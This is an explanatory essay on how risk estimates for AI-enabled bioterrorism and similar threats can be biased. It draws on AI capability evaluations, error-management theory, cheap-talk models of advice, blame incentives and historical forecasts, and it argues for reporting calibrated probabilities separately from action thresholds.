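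Other weaknesses make AI look safer. One is poor elicitation, which means failing to get a model's best performance. In one test of Mythos 5, human participants had two to three hours to analyse biological data and design new sequences. Each model had two hours of computing and an allowance of a million tokens, the units of text that AI models read and write. A million tokens from Fable 5.1 cost about $50, much less than a few hours of a specialist's time. Mythos 5 did better on nearly every measure when Anthropic gave its models more time, twice the token allowance, and the reports from earlier attempts, so the standard test had not shown the most that the model could do.

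Anthropic also has reasons to think that tests exaggerate what ordinary users would get from a model. In its experience, getting the best scientific work from a model takes expertise in both science and AI, and results get worse quickly when a user gives poor directions. The same test may understate what a patient expert could do with Mythos 5 and overstate what a novice could do, so a single adjustment for caution wouldn't correct both errors.

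The small number of participants makes the result less precise without biasing it in either direction. In the chemical weapons trial for Mythos 5, seven chemists had access to the model and three had only the internet. One unusually good or bad chemist in the smaller group could change the apparent benefit considerably. Such a trial will often leave a danger "not ruled out" if the burden is to prove safety, or "not shown" if it is to prove danger.

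The thresholds have attracted criticism for favouring the verdict "not crossed". In the Opus 4 trial, the internet group scored 25%, and Ho and Berg noticed that five times that score would have been 125%. Anthropic didn't specify whether the grading scale stopped at 100%, but if it did, no model could have reached the fivefold level that the company associated with significant additional risk. A model could still have reached the lower threshold of 2.8 times by scoring 70%.

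Anthropic has since changed its threshold for novel weapons. The Next Web reports that the threshold used to cover AI that could "significantly help" the relevant attackers, and now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. In June, Anthropic had written that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly uplift well-resourced attackers. That seems to put the model above the old threshold, though Anthropic judged it to be below the new one. The narrower definition may describe the worst case better, since many more groups could attempt an attack if they didn't need a rare specialist. Mowshowitz accepts it as a reasonable main scenario but worries that it neglects other ways AI could help, and argues that developers should need much stronger reasons to relax a rule when a new model is about to test it.

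gentic.news, a site that summarises AI research, carries a more general form of the complaint. If a developer needs positive evidence before it declares a threshold crossed, and good evidence is hard to get, uncertainty will tend to leave the model below the line. The proposed remedy is to add intermediate warning levels that take less evidence to trigger. This would help with precautions that are cheap enough to be worth taking early. It would also create more labels for readers to mistake for probabilities, unless the developer states how likely it thinks the capability is at each level.

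A forecaster who knows that a developer's verdicts lean towards "not crossed" should correct for this based on how often such verdicts have proved wrong. Nobody has a good record of these errors yet, because later tests have seldom established whether an earlier model had the disputed capability.

A developer that publishes nothing about its tests gives readers even less information than one that reports it "cannot rule out" a danger. When Ho and Berg did their survey, they found no published information about biological tests from xAI, Mistral, Alibaba or DeepSeek. A company that runs no tests never has to report that it cannot rule out a danger. Readers who treat the phrase as an alarm will therefore worry most about the developers that tested most thoroughly, and may overlook an equally capable model that nobody has tested.

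### Writing a more useful finding

Evaluators can avoid most of these misunderstandings by giving the result, the standard and their own estimate in separate sentences. For Opus 4, Anthropic might have written something like this, in which the last two percentages are invented:

> Participants with Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high as those with only the internet. We had decided that 2.8 times or less would be acceptable. The result is too close to that limit, and the trial too different from real laboratory work, for us to be confident that the model is safe. We think there is a 30% chance that the model gives novices significant help. We are applying stricter safeguards because they are worthwhile at any chance above 5%.

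Someone could argue that 30% is too high without arguing that the safeguards were unnecessary, or propose a lower threshold without claiming that the model was more capable. The evaluators could also say how likely a harmless model would have been to pass the same trial, so readers would know how much the failure to clear Opus 4 should change their minds.

Some details would have to stay private, because a full description of a biological test could help an attacker. But Ho and Berg point out that companies also withhold harmless information, such as the range of possible scores. When a company must keep the evidence secret, an outside reviewer with full access could publish a probability estimate without the details behind it. If a larger trial later reduced that estimate from 30% to 2%, the company could lift the safeguards without having to call the original decision a mistake.

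## Testing the case for deliberately biased beliefs

The best argument for inflating a probability comes from evolution. Animals often react to dangers that aren't there, and some psychologists think natural selection gave people exaggerated beliefs about certain threats because those beliefs kept their ancestors alive. If a biased belief about lions can protect people better than an accurate one, it may be reasonable to ask why people estimating the risk of an epidemic should insist on accuracy.

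### Running from lions

Panic, vomiting and coughing often start when nothing is wrong. Nesse (2018) explains in *The smoke detector principle* why a well-designed body would work this way. Suppose an animal hears a noise that a lion might have made. Running away uses 100 calories and always works. If the animal stays and there is a lion, it loses 10,000 calories on average. It should therefore run whenever the chance of a lion is above 100 / 10,000, or 1%.

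If the animal hears 100 noises that each have a 1% chance of coming from a lion, running from all of them uses 10,000 calories, as many as it would lose in the one attack it avoids. Of these flights, 99 in 100 are false alarms, though the share is lower for louder noises, which are more likely to mean a lion. In Nesse's *Natural selection and the regulation of defenses*, an impala spends 300 kilocalories on running and would lose 300,000 in an attack, so it should run even when the chance of an attack is one in 1,000, although 999 in 1,000 such flights are unnecessary.

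Neither animal needs to overestimate the danger. The impala can be perfectly calibrated, "expecting" a predator only 1 time in 1,000, and still run every time. Nesse's rule takes the optimal criterion for triggering an alarm and applies it to a body. It supports acting when the probability of danger is low, but gives no reason to believe that the probability is high.

### Error management theory

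Haselton and Buss (2000), in *Error Management Theory*, extended this reasoning to human judgement. They argued that if one kind of mistake was repeatedly more harmful than another over evolutionary history, natural selection would favour people who made the less harmful one more often, even if they made more mistakes in total.

Haselton and Buss's main example was dating. They expected men to overestimate women's sexual interest, because a man who overlooked real interest lost a chance to have children, while a man who wrongly assumed interest lost some time. They expected women to underestimate men's commitment, because a woman who trusted the wrong man could end up raising a child alone.

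In one study by Haselton and Buss, 289 students rated what 15 dating behaviours, such as holding hands, would reveal about a person's intentions, on a scale from −3 (extremely unlikely to be interested) to +3 (extremely likely). Men put women's sexual interest at 1.02 on average, while women put their own at 0.13 for the same behaviours. Women put men's interest in commitment at 1.21, and men put their own at 1.65. Haselton and Buss also predicted that men would not overestimate their sisters' sexual interest, since there was no sexual opportunity to miss. On a shorter set of questions, men did rate their sisters much lower than other women, at −1.03 against 0.02. But women rated their brothers lower than other men by an even wider margin, which the theory hadn't predicted. People may simply dislike thinking about their siblings sexually.

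Nobody can measure a woman's true interest directly, so the gap between the sexes could also mean that women understate their own. Another questionnaire in the study provides some evidence for this. Men rated women's interest at 0.12, women rated other women's at −0.34, and women rated their own at −1.69. The gap between women's ratings of other women and of themselves is about three quarters as large as the gap between men's ratings and women's self-reports.

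*Do Men Overperceive Women's Sexual Interest?* (Perilloux and Kurzban) found the usual gap again, and men kept to their ratings even when they had an incentive to change them. According to the University of Pennsylvania's *Psychology Study Questions Theory That Men Overestimate Women's Sexual Interest*, men and women in this research interpreted other women's behaviour in roughly the same way. *Sex Differences in Misperceptions of Sexual Interest* (Lee and colleagues) studied 1,226 people at speed-dating sessions. Men again tended to overestimate their partners' interest and women to underestimate it, but the difference between the sexes became negligible once the researchers allowed for other factors, including attitudes to casual sex and men's tendency to project their own interest onto women. *New psychology research suggests sexual perception is more nuanced than previously thought* (Dolan,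 2021) reports a further study that found no evidence of male overestimation.

The gap in ratings is therefore fairly reliable, but the explanation for it is uncertain. Men may overestimate women's interest because they project their own feelings, rather than because natural selection favored the less harmful mistake. This is weak evidence that unequal losses generally produce useful false beliefs, and even weaker evidence that estimators should adopt them.

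### The same behaviour from an accurate belief

*The Subtleties of Error Management* (McKay and Efferson, 2010) identifies a gap in the argument that even a perfect replication would not close. Unequal losses favour biased behaviour, meaning behaviour that leads to one kind of mistake more often than the other. But an accurate belief with a low threshold for action produces the same behaviour.

They imagine the actor George Clooney deciding whether to approach women in a bar. Suppose a missed opportunity is so much worse than a slap in the face that he should approach anyone with at least a 1% chance of being receptive. If 2% of women are receptive and he knows this, he will approach every woman he meets and get slapped 98% of the time. An onlooker might conclude that he greatly overestimates his chances, but he correctly believes they are 2%.

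The onlooker can't work out his beliefs from his behaviour because several beliefs would lead to it. He might overestimate the chance of success, exaggerate how bad it is to miss an opportunity, or wrongly think that one mistake is worse than the other. McKay and Efferson complain that the theory's supporters blur the distinction between belief and behaviour. *The Paranoid Optimist* (Haselton and Nettle, 2006), a later statement of the theory, defines adopting a belief to include "behaving" as if it were true. By that definition, the impala believes there is a lion every time it runs. McKay and Efferson accept that the dating studies are better evidence than most, because the researchers asked people for their judgements instead of watching what they did.

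*The evolution of distorted beliefs vs. mistaken choices under asymmetric error costs* (Efferson, McKay and Fehr, 2020) reports an experiment with 670 people in Zurich, designed to separate the two explanations. The players guessed whether a hidden state was red or blue. They knew the chance of red was one in three, and each received a private hint that was right 60% of the time. In some sessions, both mistakes cost the same. In others, guessing blue when the state was red cost the player 12 Swiss francs, and the opposite mistake cost 6 francs.

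A player who gets a red hint should put the chance of red at 43%. If the mistakes are equally bad, the threshold for guessing red is 50%, so the player should guess blue. If missing red is twice as bad, the threshold falls to 33%, and the player should guess red while still thinking blue is more likely. The unequal losses did make players guess red much more often, and they had a stronger effect than any other design feature the researchers varied.

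The researchers also tried to trigger a biased belief. Some players read that "we will punish you" for a wrong guess in the red state, instead of reading that their income would fall. This wording was meant to activate an evolved tendency to suspect that unseen people are behind events. It had no detectable effect on the guesses, but a few words on a screen may have been too weak to activate the tendency, so people could still have it. The experiment shows that people can respond strongly to unequal losses when they are told the losses and the odds, which is roughly the information a well-briefed official would have.

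### When a false belief does better

McKay and Efferson allow that a biased belief can be useful if something prevents an accurate one. Their example is using sound to judge when an approaching object will arrive. It is best to estimate the arrival time accurately and have a habit of getting ready early. But if the brain can't estimate the time accurately, an estimate that errs early is safer than one that errs late.

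*The evolution of error* (Johnson, Blumstein and colleagues, 2013) gives a fuller account of why evolution might produce biased beliefs rather than accurate beliefs combined with a cautious rule. People often lack good information about probabilities and losses, and the calculation is hard even if they have it. The biased belief might also take less energy to maintain or allow a faster reaction. And evolution can only modify existing brains, so it may produce an exaggerated fear when a better solution would need several changes that are harmful on their own. In a model the paper cites, animals that overestimated the risk from predators died less often than animals with unbiased estimates.

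In the simplest case, the threshold for action is fixed. An animal might be able to react only to things it thinks are more likely than not, even though it should run from a lion at a probability of 1%. Evolution could solve this problem by making the animal multiply the odds of a lion by 99. It would then believe that a true chance of 1% was 50%, and would run whenever it should. For this one decision, the false belief works as well as a lower threshold.

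The distorted belief causes problems when the animal also uses it for another decision. Suppose the animal should abandon a waterhole for good only if the chance of a lion living there is above 30%. When the true chance is 10%, the distorted belief is 92%, so the animal leaves and goes thirsty. A bias is therefore useful only if the threshold can't move, the belief serves a single purpose, the losses stay about the same, and some process sets the size of the bias. Animals that ran from every rustle would have starved, so natural selection would have limited the exaggeration. No similar process corrects a person who triples the probability of an epidemic.

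McKay and Dennett (2009), in *The evolution of misbelief*, searched for false beliefs that evolution had favoured for their own sake. They excluded cautious habits that don't require a false belief, and beliefs that were only a by-product of another useful bias. Of the candidates they considered, only positive illusions qualified, which are inflated views of one's own qualities, control over events and future. They are an awkward precedent for overestimating the probability of bioterrorism, because an official with positive illusions about the country's defences would underestimate the danger.

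### Organisations that can write their thresholds down

Government agencies and AI developers mostly lack the limits that could make a false belief useful to an animal. They can write down a threshold, set different thresholds for different measures, and change them when the losses change. The Department of Homeland Security did this with BioWatch's laboratory cutoff, and Anthropic applied stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 without having to report a higher test score.

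The need to act quickly is a weaker reason for biased beliefs in an agency than in an impala, because an agency can plan its response in advance. An officer who receives a positive air sample has no time to work out expected losses, but somebody can do that months earlier and leave an instruction, such as "telephone the hospitals after any positive result". The officer can follow it while thinking that an attack is very unlikely.

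Some organisations have thresholds that they can't easily move. Suppose a law releases emergency money only if an attack is "likely". Officials put the chance at 2%, and the measure they want to pay for is worthwhile above 0.5%. If they certify that an attack is likely, they will get the right result for that measure, much as the impala with the distorted odds runs at the right time. This is a real but narrow case for inflating the estimate. The certificate may also trigger other powers in the same law that would be justified only at 30%, and the legislature, unlike the impala, can change its threshold by replacing "likely" with a lower standard.

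A written threshold can still be a bad one. Anthropic, for example, narrowed its threshold for novel weapons as its models were getting close to it. But outsiders could read both versions and object to the change. They couldn't do the same if an estimator quietly erred high to make up for such changes, as a person who distrusts developers might prefer, because that adjustment would exist only in the estimator's head.

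Overestimating threats can also escalate competition between countries. Johnson and colleagues cite the political scientist Philip Tetlock's argument that a state is better off overestimating a rival's aggressive intentions and arming itself than assuming the rival is harmless and being attacked. But a state could arm itself as insurance while thinking the rival is probably peaceful. If both states exaggerate the threat, each will see the other's precautions as confirming its fears. A government that overestimated a rival's interest in biological weapons might expand its own secretive defensive research, giving the rival a reason to do the same.

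### Exaggerating to a minister

An adviser who accurately estimates a probability at 1% may still want to report a higher number, because the minister treats 1% as zero. This differs from the evolutionary proposal because the adviser isn't deceived and inflates the number to change what the minister does. Whether this works depends on how the minister interprets the number.

Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel analysed advice of this kind in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982). In their model, an adviser knows something that a decision-maker doesn't, the two want somewhat different actions, and the adviser can say anything without a penalty. Suppose a minister thinks the annual chance of an epidemic is equally likely to be anything from 0% to 4%, and wants the country's preparations to match the true figure. An adviser knows the true figure but wants preparations suited to a risk 0.4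 percentage points higher. Each one's loss is the square of the gap between the preparations they want and the ones they get.

If the minister believed every number, an adviser who found a risk of 1% would say 1.4%. A minister who expected this would subtract 0.4 points, so the adviser would say 1.8%, and the minister would subtract more. Johnson and colleagues describe a similar arms race in dating, where men exaggerate, women discount the exaggeration, and men exaggerate further.

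Crawford and Sobel showed that an adviser in this position can't credibly convey precise numbers, and can at best convey a rough category. With the figures above, the most informative outcome has two messages, "low" for a risk below 1.2% and "high" for anything above it. The minister responds to each with the average of its range, preparing for a 0.6% risk after "low" and a 2.6% risk after "high". An adviser who finds a risk of exactly 1.2% would like the minister to prepare for 1.6%. Both responses are one percentage point away from that, so this adviser is indifferent between the messages, and an adviser who finds a higher or lower risk does best by choosing the correct one.

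An adviser who finds a risk of 3.8% now has no way to get the minister to prepare for more than 2.6%. An honest colleague will have the same problem if the minister can't tell the two apart. The exaggeration also doesn't increase average preparation. The minister hears "low" 30% of the time and "high" 70%, so preparations still average 2%, as they would if every report were honest, but they fit the actual risk less well. If the adviser wanted preparations for a full percentage point more than the true risk, no message would be credible, and the minister would prepare for 2% whatever the adviser said.

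The adviser is also worse off with the two messages than with honest reports. Honest reports would always leave preparations 0.4 percentage points short of what the adviser wants, an average loss of 0.16 squared percentage points, compared with about 0.65 under the two messages. Advisers would therefore gain if they could commit to honesty in advance, for example by publishing their method and letting outsiders check the figure.

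The model assumes that the minister knows how biased the adviser is and responds sensibly to small risks, but real ministers may do neither. Epidemics are too rare to expose an inflated figure quickly, so ministers are more likely to discover the exaggeration by comparing several advisers or reading a leaked draft. Even then, the mixed evidence on tornado warnings suggests that false alarms don't always make people trust the next warning less. The model is good evidence that routine inflation is self-defeating when the audience is alert to it, but it can't be used to predict how alert a particular minister will be.

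### A single urgent decision

A defender of exaggeration can reply that some decisions happen only once, and too quickly for anybody to learn. In the earlier example, DNA screening was well worth its cost at a calibrated probability of 0.85%. Suppose the vote on it is tomorrow, and the minister ignores any probability below 5%. The measure will fail if the adviser reports 0.85% but pass if the adviser reports 6%. If the minister believes the exaggerated number and never uses it again, the exaggeration works as the adviser hoped.

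That reply is sound if its assumptions hold, but advisers will seldom know that they do. If the minister has already dealt with other advisers who exaggerated, a first warning will be discounted as heavily as a tenth. The minister also might not ignore small probabilities. Johnson and colleagues note that people tend to give very low probabilities too much weight, so an inflated figure could turn an overreaction into a panic. The minister is also likely to remember the figure after the vote. If the minister still believes 6% when the much costlier proposal to restrict AI models arrives the following week, the government will adopt that too, although a probability of 0.85% doesn't justify it.

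The adviser can also honestly counter the minister's habit of rounding down by stating the risk over a longer period. A risk of 0.85% a year, if it stays constant, is about 8% over ten years. The minister may find 8% much harder to dismiss, but would have to compare it with ten years of costs.

### Who is entitled to decide

Even if the exaggeration worked and nobody ever found out, there would still be an ethical objection, because the adviser would have taken the decision away from the people entitled to make it. Deciding whether to spend public money, or to stop students from asking an AI model about viruses, requires a judgement about how much burden people should bear for how much protection. Voters can remove a minister who makes that judgement badly, but if an adviser hides it inside a probability, voters can't hold the adviser responsible and the minister can't challenge it.

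A doctor who thinks a patient should take a blood thinner might say the chance of a clot is 30% when it is 3%. The drug may well be the right choice, but the patient may have a reason to fear bleeding that the doctor hasn't considered, and the false number prevents the patient from weighing the risk of a clot against the risk of bleeding. Most of us would think the doctor had wronged the patient even if the treatment went well.

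Defenders can answer that the people who would die in an epidemic also have a claim on the minister's decision, and that a minister who rounds 1% down to zero is making an arithmetic error rather than exercising a right to judge. This answer has some force when the error is plain, the harm is enormous and every honest argument has failed. But the adviser has to be sure that the minister has misunderstood the risk and doesn't simply object to the measure for other reasons, and the two can look the same from the outside.

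The permission would also be hard to limit to people who fear an epidemic. Another adviser, who believes that restrictions on AI will delay a cancer drug and cause many deaths, could use the same reasoning to understate the risk. The minister would then receive estimates of 6% and 0.1% from two advisers who both privately thought the answer was 0.85%.

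## Checking the incentives of those who estimate

An adviser who exaggerates to a minister may at least be trying to get a better decision. Analysts can also shade a number to protect themselves, because people blame them more for some mistakes than for others. An analyst who misses an attack may face a public inquiry, while one who warns of an attack that never comes may only be teased. This blame asymmetry is different from loss asymmetry, which concerns what happens to the public.

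### How blame changes a report

Suppose an analyst correctly believes that the chance of an attack next year is 1%, and can report either 1% or 10%. The table shows how much blame the analyst would face for each report, in invented units.

| Report | Blame if an attack happens | Blame if no attack happens | Average blame |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,000 | 0 | 10 |
| 10% | 200 | 2 | 4 |

Reporting 10% cuts the analyst's average blame by more than half. Their private belief is accurate, so training them to reason better about probability wouldn't change the report. A proper scoring rule would encourage honesty only if the analyst cared more about the score than about the inquiry.

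A small change in the table reverses the result. If colleagues are harsher about false warnings and the 2 becomes a 10, reporting 10% brings an average blame of about 12, and the analyst does better by saying 1%. A missed attack still brings 100 times as much blame as a false warning, but years without an attack are 99 times as common, so a little ridicule in each of them can outweigh the blame for a miss that will probably never happen. If even an honest 1% attracts ridicule, the analyst may gain by saying 0.1%. So we can't tell whether an estimate is too high or too low just from knowing that people punish misses more severely.

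Tetlock and Mellers (2011), in *Intelligent Management of Intelligence Agencies*, argue that American intelligence agencies swing between trying to avoid missed threats and trying to avoid false alarms. Critics faulted the agencies first for missing signs of the September 2001 attacks, then for overreading the evidence that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. An agency that has just missed a threat lowers its threshold for issuing warnings. The resulting false alarms damage its reputation, so it raises the threshold again, which makes another miss more likely. Tetlock and Mellers call this "accountability ping-pong". Each swing moves the agency along the same ROC curve without improving its ability to distinguish real threats from false ones.

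They also describe how analysts can avoid both kinds of blame by being vague. An analyst who writes that a regime "could" collapse can claim success whatever happens, and readers can't tell whether "could" means 20% or 80%. Tetlock and Mellers admit that their curves are speculative, since nobody knew how accurate the agencies were. The National Research Council's *Intelligence Analysis* (2011) also summarises their point that working analysts often answer more for following procedures than for being right.

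### Rain, apples and intelligence reports

Television weather forecasters face a mild form of the same problem, because viewers presumably resent an unexpected soaking more than an unused umbrella. Bickel and Kim (2008), in *Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts*, compared about 169,000 forecasts for 42 American locations with the rain that fell. When the channel gave a 20% chance of rain later the same day, which it did 4,930 times, rain fell only 5.5% of the time. Same-day forecasts averaged 23.2% overall, while rain fell 18.0% of the time. The gap was wider from April to September, when forecasts averaged 26.2% and rain fell 17.6% of the time.

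Bickel and Kim suspect that the editing software caused this bias. They don't discuss whether forecasters were protecting themselves from angry viewers, though it looks that way. Instead of setting probabilities directly, the channel's forecasters chose a description such as "isolated thunder", and a program adjusted the underlying numbers as little as possible to match it. The program seems to have treated all probabilities below about 30% as nearly the same, since they all counted as dry. That would explain why near-term forecasts from 40% to 90% were well calibrated while the low ones weren't. Forecasts for eight days ahead were also too high on average, and people rarely edited those. Fear of complaints may still have played some part, because the bias in low same-day forecasts appeared when people intervened. *Comparing NWS PoP Forecasts to Third-Party Providers* (Bickel, Floehr and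 Kim, 2011) reports that in the south-eastern United States from 2008 to 2010, rain followed 17% of the channel's 20% forecasts. That is much closer to calibration, but the figure combines all lead times.

Experiments can better isolate the effect of severity. *Investigating the Influence of Outcome Utility on Estimates of Probability* (Harris, 2009) reports one in which volunteers saw pictures of an orchard, with coloured cells standing for trees with good or bad apples. They estimated the chance that the farmer's daughter, picking at random, would choose a bad apple. Some read that the bad apples tasted sour, and others that they were fatally poisonous. Those who read about poison gave higher estimates, although everyone saw the same pictures. The effect was small, but it appeared again in two repetitions. When fewer than 5% of the trees had bad apples, even the people who read about sour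 apples put the chance at about 13% on average, so reading about poison moved estimates further from the truth.

Two experiments found no such effect when the story was about a pilot who had to drop a bomb that might land on a crowded city or, in the milder version, on empty fields. Harris suspected that the results differed because nobody could do anything more about the bomb, whereas the farmer could still keep his daughter out of the orchard. A further experiment used only the poisoned apples. Some volunteers read that the farmer had run out of ways to protect his daughter, and others read that he wanted their estimate to help him decide whether to put up an electric fence. The second group gave higher estimates. A last experiment, about debris falling from military aircraft, had a similar result with weaker statistical support. Harris published five of the seven experiments with Adam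 Corner and Ulrike Hahn in 2009.

Fear is a poor explanation for these results, since people usually feel it most when they are helpless. Harris's explanation is that people are unsure of their estimates and lean towards the safer error when somebody may act on them, which Harris considers reasonable. It is less reasonable if the farmer also considers that the apples are deadly when he decides about the fence, because he then counts the danger to his daughter twice. Nobody threatened these volunteers with blame, so people can inflate an estimate without any incentive. Most estimates of AI-enabled bioterrorism are for somebody who is considering a safeguard, and the volunteers inflated theirs in the same situation.

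Analysts with careers at stake did much better than the blame table suggests. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, checked 1,514 forecasts that 15 Canadian government analysts made about the Middle East and Africa between 2005 and 2011. The analysts were on the correct side of 50% 94% of the time. Their average forecast differed from the share of events that happened by only about 0.6 percentage points, so they showed almost no overall tendency to overestimate or underestimate probabilities.

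The analysts' main fault was underconfidence. Events they called likely happened more often than they predicted, and events they called unlikely happened less often. Mandel and Barnes could remove most of the error by moving each forecast away from 50%, for instance from 75% to 90% and from 10% to 0%. The analysts were more underconfident on harder questions and on those that mattered more to policymakers. The researchers think that having to defend forecasts to sceptical managers and clients may have made the analysts careful and cautious. A follow-up, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, again found good calibration and underconfidence in 2,013 forecasts that analysts had expressed in words.

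These results count against the simple claim that blame makes analysts exaggerate threats, but they don't settle the matter for bioterrorism. When an event is unlikely, underconfidence and exaggeration both make the estimate too high. An analyst who gives a 10% probability to an attack that deserves 1% might be afraid of blame or just reluctant to sound too sure. We can't separate these motives using the Canadian forecasts, partly because many of them predicted that something would not happen. The analysts' scale also had no value between 0% and 10%, so we can't tell whether they would have distinguished a 0.3% risk from a 3% one.

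### Swine flu in 1976

In January 1976 a flu virus related to one found in pigs spread among army recruits at Fort Dix in New Jersey, infecting more than 200 and killing one. Health officials looked for it in the surrounding communities and found only that winter's ordinary flu. In March the government's vaccination advisers concluded that a pandemic was possible, but did not give a probability. President Ford then announced a programme to vaccinate the whole country.

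Neustadt and Fineberg (1978) wrote the official post-mortem on the swine flu vaccination programme, *The Swine Flu Affair*. The epidemiologist Reuel Stallones told them that the advisers' reasoning amounted to a table with four cells. If a pandemic came and there was a programme, public health was protected. If no pandemic came, public health was fine with or without a programme. Only a pandemic without a programme would cause avoidable harm.

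This table shows why nobody needed a probability. If a false alarm does no harm, Pauker and Kassirer's formula gives an action threshold of zero, and any possibility of a pandemic justifies vaccinating everybody. But the false alarm did do harm. More than 40 million people were vaccinated against a disease that never reappeared. Some developed Guillain–Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can cause paralysis, and officials halted the programme in December. Health authorities also lost credibility.

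A realistic threshold might still have been very low. Suppose that vaccinating everybody would kill 50 people if no pandemic came and save 50,000 if one did. Counting only deaths, the threshold would be about 0.1%, and the advisers could well have put the probability above that. But the government could also have made the vaccine, stored it and waited for more cases. If vaccinating immediately would save only 10,000 more lives than waiting, the threshold for doing so would be about 0.5%. Neustadt and Fineberg criticised David Sencer, the head of the Centers for Disease Control, for combining every part of the problem into one decision with one deadline, which made it harder to compare these options.

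Blame asymmetry also affected the politicians. The written proposal in effect described a pandemic as a strong possibility with an unknown probability, and anyone could have leaked it. If Ford had turned it down and a pandemic had come, he would have looked negligent. But nobody can say that the advisers inflated the risk, because they never gave a number to compare with the evidence. If they had stated a probability of 2%, Ford could have asked what evidence would lower it and whether 2% was enough to justify vaccinating people at once.

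### A forecast for the end of 2013

In December 2008, a commission set up by the US Congress to study how to prevent terrorism with weapons of mass destruction made a bolder forecast in its report, *World at Risk*. It judged that terrorists would more likely than not use such a weapon somewhere in the world by the end of 2013, unless countries acted decisively and urgently. The commission thought biological weapons were more likely to be used than nuclear ones.

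No mass-casualty attack of that kind took place. In April 2013 a man in Mississippi did post letters containing the toxin ricin to President Obama and two other officials. Nobody was hurt, but the forecast of "use" set no minimum number of casualties, so a generous reader could count this as terrorist use of a biological weapon. The forecast also included a condition about acting urgently, so a defender can say that governments acted and prevented the attack. Tetlock and Mellers call such warnings self-negating prophecies, because a warning that prompts an effective response will look wrong afterwards. Even so, the commission gave a deadline and an approximate probability, so people can check its forecast in a way they can't check the swine flu advice.

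If "more likely than not" means 51%, the commission gave a 49% chance to the actual outcome, five years without an attack. Somebody who put the risk at 1% a year would have given that outcome a 95% chance. The outcome therefore favours the lower estimate by about two to one, which is weak evidence. A longer record is more informative. A 51% chance over five years corresponds to about 13% a year. At that rate, the chance of reaching the end of 2025 without an attack was about 9%, compared with 84% at 1% a year. Assuming the annual chance stayed constant, the longer record favours the lower figure by more than nine to one. This is good evidence that 13% a year was too high for that period, but it doesn't show that the risk is negligible or that it will stay the same as AI improves.

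We also can't tell from the failed forecast why the commissioners chose their figure. A body created to prevent attacks has a reason to sound urgent, but honest commissioners could have reached the same judgement from the same intelligence. To establish that they inflated the number, we would need their private estimates from 2008, or a series of similar forecasts that erred in the same direction.

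### Pressures to understate

Other people gain from low estimates. An AI developer that calls its new model dangerous may have to delay the release or turn away paying customers, and the staff who test the model usually work for the same company. Officials may worry that speaking frankly about the risk will cause panic. Britain's public inquiry into BSE, or mad cow disease, concluded in 2000 that the government had been preoccupied with preventing an alarmist overreaction, and that its campaign of reassurance had been a mistake. The inquiry also found that the government had sincerely believed the risk to people was remote, so the fear of panic seems to have affected what it told the public more than what it thought. Experts face subtler pressure to estimate low. A virologist who gives a 5% chance to something that has never happened risks looking foolish to colleagues every year it doesn't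 happen.

Developers can gain from high estimates too. A warning that the next model might help someone build a weapon also advertises the model's capability, and smaller rivals may find strict safety rules harder to afford. If self-interest shaped a company's verdicts, we would expect it to be strict where that would burden it little and lenient where that would burden it a lot. Anthropic's treatment of Mythos 5 fits this to some extent. The company treated the model as above the threshold for known weapons, for which it already had safeguards, and later narrowed the threshold for novel weapons as its models approached that threshold. But there are innocent explanations, including that help with novel weapons is harder to measure. Anthropic also raised one of its risk ratings in August further than it thought its arguments required, which is the opposite of what a company eager to reassure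 people would do.

Biosecurity organisations depend on donors and governments who believe the threat is serious, and they tend to attract staff who already believe it, which suggests that their estimates will be biased upwards. But an organisation that raises too many alarms may lose its influence, and many biosecurity specialists avoid describing attacks in detail for fear of helping an attacker, which can make their public case look weaker than it is. In forecasts of Active Site's laboratory trial, biosecurity experts overestimated how many novices would succeed, but virologists, whose funding mostly doesn't depend on fear of bioterrorism, overestimated by more. This is a little evidence that the error came more from forgetting how hard laboratory work is for beginners than from protecting their funding.

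Nobody has measured the net bias of AI companies or biosecurity organisations. Their incentives give some reason to expect that companies understate danger when a finding of danger would delay a profitable release, and that biosecurity organisations overstate it in public appeals. That is too little to justify multiplying or dividing their estimates by a fixed amount. Asking the same experts for both a public estimate under their own names and an anonymous one that will be scored would give better evidence. Consistently higher public estimates would mean the experts were inflating them, while lower ones would more likely reflect fear of ridicule. To check the companies, outside evaluators with full access and no stake in the release could assess the same models. A few disagreements would mean little, but if the company gave the lower danger rating every time over many assessments, that would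 be hard to explain as honest disagreement.

Until then, a reader can give a warning less weight without assuming the opposite is true. Suppose an organisation would issue a warning in 90% of cases where a threat is serious and in 60% of cases where it isn't. Its warning then multiplies the odds of a serious threat by 1.5, raising a probability of 10% to about 14%. If it would issue the warning in every case, the warning isn't evidence either way, and the probability should stay at 10%. The organisation's need for donations is no reason to lower it to 5%.

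### Checks for a reader

The direction of the errors is the most useful thing to check in a track record, because a forecaster can have a respectable score and still put nearly every threat too high. Epidemics are too rare to test this, but smaller events happen often enough, such as a laboratory trial finding uplift or a model passing a certain test by a certain date. Suppose an organisation gives a 5% chance to each of 100 such events and only one happens. If its forecasts were calibrated and the events independent, the chance of one or fewer happening would be only about 4%. The record should include forecasts near the probability in question, because someone who is accurate about 30% and 70% events may be careless with those below 1%.

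A second check is whether the estimators judged probability and severity separately. One group can estimate the chance of an event while another estimates the damage, so that nobody starts with a frightening total and divides it into parts. Harris's orchard also suggests a direct test, in which researchers could ask two groups of experts how likely a novice is to complete the same laboratory task, but tell only one group that the skill would help with a pandemic virus. If that group gave higher answers, severity would be affecting its estimates. The test wouldn't work for estimates of how many people would attempt an attack, because a weapon's deadliness can affect who wants it.

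Political scorekeepers can also keep the two judgements apart. Tetlock and Mellers propose that agencies grade analysts with a score that treats overestimates and underestimates alike, then show politicians how the results would change if misses counted for more. Politicians who thought even a 1% chance of a miss intolerable could defend that weight in public, but couldn't press the analysts for a higher probability. Tetlock and Mellers acknowledge the obvious difficulty that few politicians would admit to tolerating any chance of missing an attack on an American city, although zero tolerance for misses, taken literally, would require accepting any number of false alarms.

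Readers can also ask an estimator what evidence would lower the estimate. Suppose someone puts the annual risk at 1%, thinks there is a 30% chance that the next laboratory trial will be alarming, and would raise the estimate to 2% if it were. To be consistent, they must lower it to about 0.6% if the trial is reassuring. Similarly, a developer who says the risk is low should be able to name a result that would raise their estimate.

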